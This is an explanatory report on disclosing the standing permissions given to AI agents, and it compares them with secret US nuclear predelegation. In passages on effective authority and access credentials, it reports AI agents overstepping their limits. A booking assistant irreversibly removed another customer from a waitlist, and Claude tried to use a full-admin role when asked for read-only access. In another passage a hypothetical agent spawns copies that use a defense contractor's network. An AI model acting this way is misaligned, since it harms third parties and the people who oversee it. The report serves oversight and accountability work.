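# Disclosing the standing permissions given to AI agents to legislators and the public

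## What a standing permission to an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or other software, whereas a simple chatbot only produces text. A standing permission is authority that a person or institution grants an agent in advance to take a class of actions without asking for approval each time. For example, an agent might have standing permission to pay invoices, issue refunds or change a company's computer systems without anyone reviewing each action.

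Whoever grants a standing permission decides once, for cases that have not yet happened. When a case arises, outsiders have no separate decision to examine, and they may not know that the permission exists. This problem is older than AI. Heads of government have secretly authorized military commanders to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies, an arrangement called predelegation.

### The basic terms

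An AI assistant that drafts an email leaves a person to send it. The National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a calendar and can accept invitations, move appointments and send the confirmations while its owner is offline. The AI company Anthropic draws the same line in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents.

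The law is less settled. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act does not define "agent"; it regulates "AI systems", a category that includes agents. In the United States, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has changed its term within a year. Its February concept paper used "AI agents", but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI agents", where SI stands for super intelligence. Anyone drafting a disclosure duty should therefore define "agent" in the text.

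A standing permission can be as small as an instruction to a calendar agent to accept any invitation from the owner's own team. Coding agents, which write and run software, let users choose on screen between approving a single action and granting a standing permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that in two widely used ones, the broader permission lasts for the session or longer.

The scope of a permission defines which actions an agent may take, on what, up to what size, under which conditions and until when. The calendar agent's permission, for example, might cover only team meetings, in working hours, until the end of the month. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations whose agents may edit files inside the user's project folders without asking, but must ask before they write anywhere else in the user's home directory. The system requires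 this because those other files include the agent's own settings, and an agent that could rewrite them without asking could widen its own permission.

Scope of this kind limits where an agent acts but does little to define the purpose of its actions. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying inside the workspace they had been given.

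Sub-delegation means passing some or all of a permission on to another person or agent, as when the calendar agent hands the booking of a train to a travel agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a fictional example set in 2030, in which a phone app offers to improve a slow internet connection and the owner taps "Yes". The agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service built on another company's model, while small agents from a third company probe the router and nearby access points. Three months later the FBI calls because the agents have been using a defense contractor's network. The owner gave one permission to one agent, and by the time of the call several of the agents that relied on it no longer exist. Current systems already create subagents, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber and signals intelligence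 agency.

An agent's effective authority is everything it can do with the access it holds, whether or not its written permission allows it. In August 2026, ABC News reported a case that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited as a warning. A user asked an AI assistant to reserve gym classes. The assistant booked beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. Nobody had given the assistant authority over other customers' places, but the booking system allowed it to change them.

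### Use, capability and permission

It is easy to confuse what an organization uses an agent for, what the agent is able to do, and what it may do without asking. For example, a hypothetical city parking office uses an agent to answer drivers' questions about fines. The agent is able to change any record in the fines database because the office gave it a clerk's login. Its permission is narrower. It may cancel a fine of up to $100 when the driver sends proof of payment, and it must refer anything larger to a supervisor.

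Suppose a neighboring city runs the same product for the same purpose, but lets it only draft replies for a clerk to send. On a public list of AI uses, both cities would enter "answers enquiries about parking fines". A reader could not tell that the first city's agent gives up public revenue on its own while the second city's only drafts letters. Nor would the reader learn that the first city's agent could cancel every fine on record if it went wrong. Use-case inventories, the lists that some governments publish of what their agencies use AI for, can have this gap.

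Real product categories are just as uninformative. In Nannini and colleagues' table of agent types, "customer service" covers searching a knowledge base, retrieving a customer's order history and processing refunds, so someone who knows only the category does not know whether the agent can move money. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic compliance task is to compile an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons.

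A list of an agent's tools would be better than a list of its uses, but disclosure also has to cover how the agent is configured. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, separates an agent's "action space", the set of things it can do, from its autonomy. The agent's tools determine its action space. Its autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system, so the same agent with the same tools may stop for approval at every step or run through dozens of steps from one instruction.

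### How an agent comes to hold a permission

People probably most often give a standing permission through an approval setting in the product, which determines when the agent stops to ask. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes three main settings for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In the default mode, the agent works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and asks the user before doing anything outside it. Full Access removes the sandbox, and the agent no longer has to ask. In Auto-review, a separate AI agent, instead of the user, decides on each request to leave the sandbox.

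Not every product lets users grant standing permissions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, they found no way to give advance approval for actions that fell under a permission policy. In its agent mode, they could not set any permissions for the remote browser that the model controls.

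Automated review makes the scope of a permission harder to state. A user who turns it on permits any action the reviewing model approves, and no list of those actions exists because the model evaluates each one in context. An organization can disclose that it uses a reviewing model and what rules it gave the model, but it cannot state an exact limit the way the parking office can with "$100".

An access credential is a password, key or token that another system accepts as proof that the agent is allowed in. Credentials often grant more access than anyone intended. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which staff asked the company's model, Claude, to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check stopped it. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind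 of their own* reports a survey, commissioned by the security firm Aembit, in which nearly three-quarters of respondents said that agents often receive more access than necessary. Just over half said that agents at least occasionally inherit access meant for people or other systems. Aembit sells access controls and so has an interest in such answers, but NIST also takes the problem seriously. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST asked how to limit an agent to the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need.

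A written policy grants permission in words, which someone must then translate into settings and credentials. The policy may be a company's rule that agents can approve purchases below some amount, or a government-wide standard such as the addendum on agentic AI that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) issued in June for public agencies. Policies fail at this translation step. If the parking office's $100 limit exists only in a memorandum, the clerk's login will let the agent cancel a $5,000 fine.

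Public authority can also come from a statute. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions under social security law, and treats those decisions as the official's own. In the armed forces, permission may come from an order. A captain who orders a ship's close-in defensive gun into automatic mode has authorized it to fire on incoming missiles without a further command. The benefits program and the gun need not be AI agents as this report uses the term, but a statute or an order could authorize an agent in the same way. Unlike a statute, which is normally public from the day it passes, a military order may be secret from the start.

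### How often agents act without step-by-step approval

The most detailed figures are for programmers, who adopted agents early and whose tools keep records. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them had apparently switched from approving each action to watching the agent work.

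At that time the product requested permission by default. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for most of its individual and team plans, so that new sessions start in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. By a later release, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the built-in default on every plan. A user who has never changed the setting has therefore granted a standing permission.

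Many users had already granted much wider permissions. Anthropic reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and nearly all of these users had a rule so broad that it effectively let the agent run anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

When the product still asked for permission, users approved 97% of the prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results in support of its own product decision, and people in a paid test may take less care than they would with their own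 files. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Of the 203 developers it asked, who were not a representative sample, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. An organization's statement that a person approves every action may therefore be true even if that person reviews few of the actions closely.

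At OpenAI, sessions under Auto-review stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions under manual approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent. The reviewer refused seven, and three ended with a question to a human.

Outside programming, most of the evidence comes from surveys, and their results differ. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) covers a survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. In it, 41% said their organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21%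 said they let agents initiate financial transactions, and 19% said they let agents sign and execute contracts.

PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) found in July that 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited their agents to looking things up. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) reports that in July, 75% of firms either let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone or planned to within a year. That share fell to 56% in August.

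Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the samples. EY questioned only large organizations that already use agents, and a retailer's stock assistant has little in common with a software firm's deployment agent. Unattended action seems to be ordinary in software work, common for some decisions in large organizations, and still rare in parts of the economy. Tools that allow more of it are spreading. Stein used downloads to measure tool use and found that tools for changing things, rather than reading or analyzing them, rose from 27% to 65% of agent tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

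These figures all count sessions, prompts, downloads or survey answers, not permissions. An outsider can learn from EY's survey that about a fifth of organizations let agents start payments, but not which organizations do, up to what amount, or on whose authority.

### Who could be told, and by what means

Disclosure could go to several kinds of recipient with different needs. The legislature makes laws and approves spending, so it needs to know what kinds of authority the executive has given to software. A committee whose members have security clearance can read material that the full chamber cannot. A regulator or auditor has the staff, and often the legal power, to demand the underlying records. Affected people have a narrower and more urgent interest. For example, a driver whose appeal has failed wants to know whether an agent decided it and who can reverse the decision. The general public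 includes voters, journalists and researchers, but also people looking for an agent to trick. If a limit of $100 is published, a fraudster can claim $99 to stay under it.

Standing permissions can be disclosed through four instruments. A permission register lists the standing permissions in force, their scope and the officials responsible for them, and is updated whenever a permission changes. A periodic report summarizes each quarter or year, which suits a legislature but can leave its information months out of date. Notification is a duty to tell a legislature or regulator about a specific event within a fixed time. For example, the parking office might have to report that it has raised its agent's limit from $100 to $10,000. In an audit, someone other than the reporting body checks whether a disclosure is complete and true.

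Audit may be the hardest to supply because it depends on records that many organizations do not keep. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions. In the survey reported by Help Net Security, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

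Each recipient could in principle receive any of the four, in full or in part, in public or in secret. The choice is about who should learn what about these permissions, when they should learn it, and how anyone can check that it is true.

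## How nuclear authority was delegated in secret

From 1956 onward, US presidents gave military commanders standing permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, a practice known as predelegation. The public was told that only the president could make that decision. Documents showing otherwise came out between 1998 and 2018, and parts of them are still secret. Predelegation is probably the best-documented case of a government hiding a standing permission from its legislature, its allies and its voters.

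Planners wanted nuclear weapons to be always available, even after a surprise attack, but never used by accident or without authority. They also wanted civilians to control them more tightly than any other weapon. The security scholars Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call this a trilemma, because a measure that served one aim often weakened another. If a first strike killed the president, forces that waited for a presidential order might never fire. Predelegation dealt with that danger by giving the order beforehand, but it somewhat weakened the other two aims.

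### What Eisenhower authorized

President Dwight Eisenhower first delegated nuclear authority for air defense. On April 19, 1956, he approved the use of atomic weapons against attacking aircraft, and detailed procedures followed on December 7. Most of these weapons would have exploded over the United States and Canada. Both dates appear in a later order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, which the State Department published as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*.

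Eisenhower had also asked the State and Defense Departments for a broader policy. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarizes a February 1957 draft that already ruled out nuclear use against minor attacks. The draft limited commanders to the size and number of weapons they needed and required them to report any use to the president immediately. On May 15, two State Department officials advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept delegation to the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers (Smith and Bowie, 1957, *Use of Nuclear Weapons*). The final authorization is dated May 22, 1957.

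Officials then had to turn the policy into instructions, and Eisenhower repeatedly tightened their wording. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes a June 1958 meeting at which Eisenhower objected that giving authority to a "local commander" would go too far. The two departments submitted a full draft that August. In December, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that requests and publishes secret government records, Eisenhower insisted that commanders not sub-delegate without specific presidential approval. The example given was the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe. In November 1959, Eisenhower told Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

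The date of approval is not entirely clear. The National Security Archive (2001) places the approval, subject to later revision, in early 1959, while its *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) places it in late 1959. The earlier date may be for the general instructions and the later one for the versions for individual commanders. Revisions continued until May 1960.

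Eisenhower delegated nuclear authority to the secretary of defense and to the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command, among others. He expected only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, which allowed the use of nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked the United States from the sea, if Soviet or Chinese forces made a major assault on major US forces abroad, or if a nuclear attack hit the United States. A border skirmish did not qualify, but a major assault on US forces with conventional weapons did. As Burr points out, if Soviet-led troops had overrun American units in West Germany with conventional weapons, the European commander could have responded with nuclear ones.

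The permissions had real limits. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, published by the State Department, made Strategic Air Command's permission effective only until its commander could reach the president or a successor. Commanders also had to make sure they did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". The Atlantic commander had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use them all. This commander could assume that the United States had been attacked only after establishing that communication was impossible. As far as the censored text shows, losing contact with Washington could therefore count as evidence of war.

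Commanders may not have followed Eisenhower's restriction on sub-delegation. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans in this period, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, passed the authority to the next level of command. Communications between Washington and Felt's headquarters in Hawaii failed for part of every day. This is one participant's account, not a released order.

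### Kennedy and Johnson keep the instructions

In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President John F. Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war if unable to reach the president. Kennedy let the instructions stand, and they remained in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961–62 and the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide on a launch. Yet in March 1964 he recommended updated instructions to President Lyndon Johnson, who approved them on March 26.

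The clearest summary of the delegated authority is Bundy's one-page note to President Johnson, *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* (1964), which lists four emergencies. Against an air or space attack on the United States, or an imminent missile attack from the sea, commanders could use nuclear weapons without calling the president if the call would take too long, but only on military targets in the air or at sea. After a nuclear attack on the United States, or a major assault on US forces overseas, they had to make every effort to reach the president first. Commanders under assault overseas could strike the attacking forces but not the Soviet Union itself.

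Bundy's note described the authorized retaliation for an attack on the United States as a strike on the Soviet Union. According to the National Security Archive (2018), the instructions, code-named Furtherance, allowed retaliation against the whole "Sino-Soviet" bloc, including China and every allied country except Yugoslavia, even if some of them had taken no part in the attack. Johnson could not have learned this from the note alone, though the Joint Chiefs had briefed him in March and may have explained it then.

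Johnson's advisers did not correct the instructions until October 1968, at a meeting described in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012). The existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, even if the original attack was conventional or accidental. The new version let commanders respond to one country only, in a limited way, and required them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, by then the national security adviser, called the old arrangement "dangerous". The main US war plan had let a president spare individual countries by late 1962, so for about six years the standing permission was cruder than the orders a living president could give.

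Little is public about what happened to the delegations after Johnson's presidency. Burr could not establish whether President Richard Nixon changed Johnson's policy. Feaver and Geers cite a reported plan to revoke some or all of the delegations in 1976, while the analyst Bruce Blair concluded that predelegation lasted at least through the late 1980s. It is unknown whether any delegation exists today.

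### What Congress, allies and voters heard

Some of the delegation became public early. In October 1958 General Earle Partridge of the North American Air Defense Command told the *New York Times* that his command was the only one that could fire a nuclear weapon in combat without the president's specific approval. That may have been accurate, since the other commanders' instructions were still in draft. According to Feaver and Geers, General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command, told Congress he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. Congress therefore had a hint of the wider arrangement but did not know its terms.

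The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1975), written at the request of a House subcommittee's chairman, could not establish whether any president had delegated that authority. The Defense Department had told the Service that only the president could authorize the use of nuclear weapons and that controls prevented any use without presidential authority. Such a reply can be literally true under predelegation, because the president has given the authority beforehand. The subcommittee's hearings the following March did not settle the question either. Gerald Miller, a retired vice admiral, confirmed the air-defense delegation but said he seriously doubted that Eisenhower had made the wider ones.

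A federal statute requires the president's delegations of functions to officials to be published in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, but the nuclear delegations never were. The Congressional Research Service thought Congress probably could not impose this requirement on a president acting as commander in chief, so a law requiring publication of military permissions may meet the same objection.

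In March 1964 the country had no vice president, so the Speaker of the House was next in line for the presidency. According to notes of Johnson's briefing that month, McNamara held nuclear authority if commanders could reach neither a president nor a vice president. Congress therefore had a direct stake in the secret arrangement, which passed over the Speaker. Burr gives no sign that anyone told the Speaker.

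US officials meant to keep allies uninformed. At the June 1958 meeting, Dulles predicted that the instructions would leak to allied governments, which would then try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even expel US forces. Eisenhower answered that the few commanders who read the instructions would have to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. The order to European Command, printed as the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*, made nuclear use subject to agreements with the host government, "if any". NATO members had a general promise of consultation when time and circumstances allowed. The released papers do not make clear how much any of them knew about the delegations.

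Johnson gave voters the most direct denial during the 1964 presidential campaign. His Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, proposed giving local commanders authority over small nuclear weapons. In Seattle on September 16, Johnson said that the president alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Six days later, Bundy advised him that this position was inaccurate and could be called deceptive. Bundy preferred a public statement that presidential instructions already existed for "very specialized contingencies".

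Johnson did not correct the record. On September 24, according to the LBJ Presidential Library's *Telephone conversation # 5656* (1964), Bundy reported that two senior generals would meet Eisenhower about the campaign issue. Eisenhower knew the truth and, as a Republican, might have been expected to help Goldwater. The catalog entry does not cover what the generals said, and these papers do not give Johnson's reason for staying silent. Voters chose between the candidates believing that Johnson opposed any advance delegation, although he had renewed a secret one that March.

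### Forty years to disclosure

In 1983, the historian David Rosenberg published perhaps the earliest reference to the predelegation instructions. Other researchers began requesting the instructions in 1989, and the National Security Archive filed its own request in 1993. In March 1998, the Archive published the first 16 official documents, many of them heavily redacted. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that the White House would not comment, though other sources said some elements of predelegation still existed.

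Fuller texts came out because an appeals body, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, could overrule the departments that held them. Later in 1998, the panel released the complete 1957 authorization and Bundy's summary. By then it had overruled the departments, in whole or in part, on 81 of 96 documents. On April 4, 2001, it released the main instructions with passages still missing. The Defense Department's representative had apparently objected that some of the text related to war plans then in effect.

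The delays varied widely:

| What was secret | Date | When it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defense authorization | April 1956 | October 1958, in a newspaper interview | 2½ years |
| General authorization | May 1957 | March 1998 with heavy cuts, complete later that year | About 41 years |
| Main instructions to commanders | 1959 | April 2001, with cuts | 41 to 42 years |
| Bundy's summary for Johnson | September 1964 | 1998 | 34 years |
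| End of the automatic full response | October 1968 | November 2012 | 44 years |
| Which countries "Sino-Soviet" covered | March 1964 | 2018 | 54 years |

Johnson died in 1973 and Bundy in 1996, both before the documents became public, so neither had to defend the 1964 denial against them. Later releases did not always reveal more than earlier ones. Burr describes a 1968 cable in which reviewers blacked out a paragraph about presidential control of the war plan, although an earlier release had included it.

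### Whether the reasons for secrecy hold up

Deterrence, the most obvious reason for secrecy, supports hiding the procedures for predelegation but not its existence. An enemy who knew the exact procedures might find a way to defeat them or to imitate the signs of an attack. But predelegation was meant to guarantee retaliation after a strike on Washington, and an enemy who does not know about that guarantee has less reason to fear retaliation. Feaver and Geers argue that revealing some information helps deterrence while revealing too much hurts it. Britain keeps only the instructions secret. The public knows that prime ministers write a letter telling submarine commanders what to do in a nuclear war, but the letter stays in a safe and is normally destroyed unread.

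The air-defense case also suggests that the United States could have disclosed more. Partridge described the air-defense authority in a newspaper in 1958, and the Pentagon was still reminding commanders of it in 1968, so publicity evidently did not force presidents to withdraw it. But air defense was the easiest part of the delegation to justify. Public knowledge that generals could order strikes on Soviet territory might have increased the already strong Soviet fears of a first strike.

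The documents support the second reason, allied reaction, as a real motive. Dulles's fear was also plausible, because a war in Europe would have been fought on allied territory. He worried that governments with good reason to object would do so, not that disclosure would help the Soviet Union. Secrecy of this kind protects a permission from the objections of the people it endangers, and whoever decides on disclosure should weigh it separately from secrecy against an enemy.

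Domestic reaction is harder to judge because Johnson's reasons are not known. Bundy knew the instructions and was willing to have the president acknowledge them in the middle of a campaign, which is strong evidence that admitting they existed would have done little damage to national security. Fear of political embarrassment more likely explains the silence, though no released document proves it.

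Finally, officials wanted to preserve US freedom of action. Dulles worried that the instructions might lead to restrictions on it, and secrecy did keep Congress and the allies from adding any. Secrecy also reduced the number of people who could notice a mistake. In 1960 General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected that the main war plan would attack China even if China had done nothing, and planners soon added options to spare individual countries. The Furtherance instructions had the same defect until 1968. More readers might have exposed it sooner, but this is uncertain, because McNamara had read the instructions and favored more flexible war plans, yet did not fix it.

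Secrecy extended even to people inside the government who needed to know. Burr reports that people writing top-secret studies on the weaknesses of military communications could not freely discuss predelegation, although it was the government's main answer to those weaknesses. Secrecy also hid the safeguards from the public. In 1964 Johnson could have told voters that commanders had to try to reach the president before retaliating, that an attack on troops overseas did not permit a strike on the Soviet Union, and that the authority lapsed once communications returned. Instead, the public had to choose between a false assurance and Goldwater's proposal.

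The Soviet Union went further toward automation with Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand. According to Feaver and Geers, it provided for a nuclear response if it detected physical signs of a nuclear strike. By most accounts the system was only partly automatic, because a duty crew still had to send the final launch order. Soviet leaders did not announce it during the Cold War, so it could do little to deter an attack.

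### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

A commander with predelegated nuclear authority and an AI agent with a standing permission both act on approval given in advance. Common reasons for giving it are the need for speed and the risk of lost contact. Feaver and Geers compare nuclear predelegation with defense against cyberattacks, where the damage is often done before a commander can collect evidence. They conclude that the cyber equivalent may be an automated authority to respond, rather than one given to an officer. They wrote in 2017, a year before a classified directive on cyber operations that the White House at first withheld from Congress.

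Effective authority, the practical ability to act, is a problem with both nuclear commanders and AI agents. A commander who may have to act after Washington is gone must hold everything needed to issue a valid launch order. Feaver and Geers explain that such a commander can therefore also issue an invalid order that looks valid to everyone below. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019) argues that all nuclear states at some stage hand over the ability to use the weapons, regardless of who has formal authority. An agent with a clerk's login is in the same position as the commander, on a much smaller scale. In both cases, disclosing only the written instructions would omit what the commander or agent is able to do.

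The comparison is weaker on the question of who holds the permission. Eisenhower gave authority to a handful of senior officers with decades of training, had Gates talk to them, and could dismiss any of them. A company may run thousands of copies of an agent, and a single agent may start others that no official has ever heard of. The nuclear instructions also stayed basically the same from 1959 until 1968, whereas a coding agent's default permissions can change with an ordinary product update. A report to a legislature every few years might have been frequent enough for Furtherance, but it would be useless for most agents.

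Delegating authority to AI agents is also less often necessary. In the gravest nuclear cases, commanders could use their authority only if they could not reach the president. Someone who lets an agent send emails or pay invoices unattended can usually be reached but has chosen not to be asked. A lack of time to ask justifies some permissions for agents, such as blocking a cyberattack, but most need a different defense.

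An agent's permission can also be used far more often and less visibly. No commander ever used the predelegated nuclear authority, and if one had, the world would have known within hours. An agent may use its permission thousands of times a day, and only the customer may notice a wrongly refused refund. Harm from agents can therefore accumulate through acts that nobody would report individually. But frequent use also produces evidence. An auditor can sample an agent's past actions and compare them with its permission, whereas people could judge Eisenhower's instructions only by their wording and by trust in the officers who held them.

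## The case for disclosure and the case against it

A government might publish the fact that an agent may act without asking, give a legislative committee the exact limits, and show the technical settings only to an auditor. Each argument for disclosure supports some of these steps, and most objections rule out only some of them. For example, publication also informs enemies and cheats, but that objection may not apply to a confidential report to a few legislators.

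### Four arguments for disclosure

One argument starts from what a legislature is for:

1. A legislature is responsible for limiting, funding and, if necessary, withdrawing the powers that the executive uses.
2. It cannot do this with a power it does not know exists.
3. Therefore, the executive should tell the legislature which standing permissions it has granted.

Legislators need to know what to ask about. Law professor David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* distinguishes deep secrets, where officials also hide the fact that they are hiding something, from shallow secrets, where the public knows what it is being denied. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out that people can hardly request records they do not know exist. A committee preparing a hearing has the same difficulty. Even a good question may get a misleading answer, as happened when Congress's researchers asked about nuclear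 delegation in the 1970s. This argument requires only that the legislature know about the permissions, so a confidential report would satisfy it.

People affected by an agent's decisions need something else:

1. A person harmed by an official decision should be able to contest it.
2. One ground for contesting a decision is that whoever made it had no authority to do so.
3. Nobody can use that ground without knowing the limits of the authority.
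4. Therefore, people affected by an agent's decision should be able to learn the limits of its permission.

Suppose the parking office's agent must refer any fine above $100 to a supervisor, but it rejects an appeal against a $250 fine without doing so. The driver sees only a letter from the city, doesn't know the agent lacked the authority, and pays. A secret report to the city council would not help the driver. But the driver needs to see only the entry for this agent, not every permission the city has granted.

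A third argument is that a disclosed permission is harder to widen quietly. It assumes that people have everyday reasons to widen permissions because each request for approval interrupts somebody, and the very broad rules that many users of Anthropic's coding agent have written for it support this assumption. Once a limit is on record, an official who raises it must either change the record, which others can see, or leave it false and risk being blamed. But outsiders will notice a changed record only if somebody compares the versions, and disclosure does not stop an official from widening a permission openly.

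Finally, disclosure lets outsiders find mistakes that the people who wrote a permission overlooked. Outsiders know things the writers do not and have less reason to defend the text. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that when a decision system is inaccurate, secrecy keeps the people it judges from noticing and complaining. They also expect disclosure to make organizations check their own systems more carefully. It is unclear how many readers are needed to find the errors. A few experts with security clearance might find most of the errors in a military permission, while drivers are more likely than experts to discover that a parking agent cannot read receipts from a certain bank.

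### The publication rule for human delegates

Section 301 of Title 3 of the U.S. Code, enacted in 1951, requires presidents to publish delegations in the *Federal Register*. It lets the president empower the heads of departments and agencies, and other officials whose appointment needs the Senate's consent, to perform a function "without approval, ratification, or other action by the President", which is close to a definition of a standing permission. The president must put the delegation in writing, may attach conditions, and may revoke it at any time. The president also remains responsible for what the official does with it.

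These delegations can be very specific. An order from June 1951, printed beneath the section in the code, lists one by one the powers given to the secretary of the interior, down to approving rules on the sale of helium for medical use. It also says the secretary may pass many of these powers to the deputy secretary.

An ordinary modern example is the White House's *Delegation of Authority Under Section 1069 of the National Defense Authorization Act* (2018). President Donald Trump signed it on October 26, and the *Federal Register* printed it five days later, on a single page. It makes the secretary of defense responsible for reporting to Congress on how cyber-enabled information operations affect national security. The secretary must consult seven named officials, and the delegation extends to any future law with substantially the same requirement. A reader learns who holds the authority,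 on what terms and for how long, but nothing secret about the operations.

Many delegations fall outside the rule. Section 301 applies to functions that the president holds "by law", and presidents can argue that this excludes command of the armed forces because that power comes directly from the Constitution. Section 302, which PolicyRisk reprints, preserves any "existing or inherent right" of the president to delegate. It also requires no express authorization where the law already presumes that an official acts for the president. Section 301 covers only the president's delegations, so a department head's delegations to subordinates are also excluded.

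An AI agent is not an official whom the Senate could confirm, so the section does not cover permissions granted to software, but it is a useful precedent. Presidents have had to publish delegations under it for 75 years, and the government has kept delegating. This is only modest evidence that publication is harmless, because presidents who wanted secrecy could often rely on other authority.

### The double black box

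In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that AI will make secret government decisions even harder to oversee. The outer box is official secrecy, which hides national security decisions from the public and from many officials, who see only the secrets they need for their own work. The inner box is the AI system, whose designers often cannot trace how it reached a result. When an agency uses such a system in secret, outsiders cannot see the decision, and even the officials who made it cannot fully explain it.

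Congress depends on the executive for information about secret programs and has few expert staff. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) writes that legislators may therefore not know how much autonomy a weapon has, or whether AI helped produce an intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks's main case study is cyber operations, where two countries' automated tools could escalate an exchange into armed conflict before Congress had any say in the use of force.

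Courts provide less oversight because they must wait for someone to bring a case, as Deeks explained in a lecture covered in Handrinos's *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (2026), and they usually defer to the executive on national security. People who do not know that an agent acted on their case are unlikely to sue.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US agencies, can often see classified material, but they depend on the executive they inspect. The Intercept's *Justice Department Watchdog Fears Redaction Creep Will Obstruct Oversight* (2015) reports that the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that year that inspectors general had no right to "all" information. The department's inspector general was then receiving redacted FBI records. Congress passed a law the following year that strengthened inspectors general's access. *White House Inspection* (2026) lists mass firings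 of inspectors general among the reasons that few people are satisfied with how the executive investigates itself.

Deeks wants Congress to pass a law, modeled on the one for covert action, that would require the president to personally approve high-risk uses of AI and notify Congress. In the podcast *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein objected that such oversight gets past government secrecy but not the opacity of the AI itself. A committee can summon an official, but the official may be unable to say why the system chose one target over another. Deeks conceded most of this, but replied that officials who expect the question will demand systems that can give some explanation, and that Congress can withhold money until a system is accurate enough.

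Rozenshtein's objection is weaker against disclosing permissions, because people can know which actions a model may take without approval even if they don't understand how it chooses them. That information is in the outer box of government secrecy, and officials can disclose it whenever they decide to.

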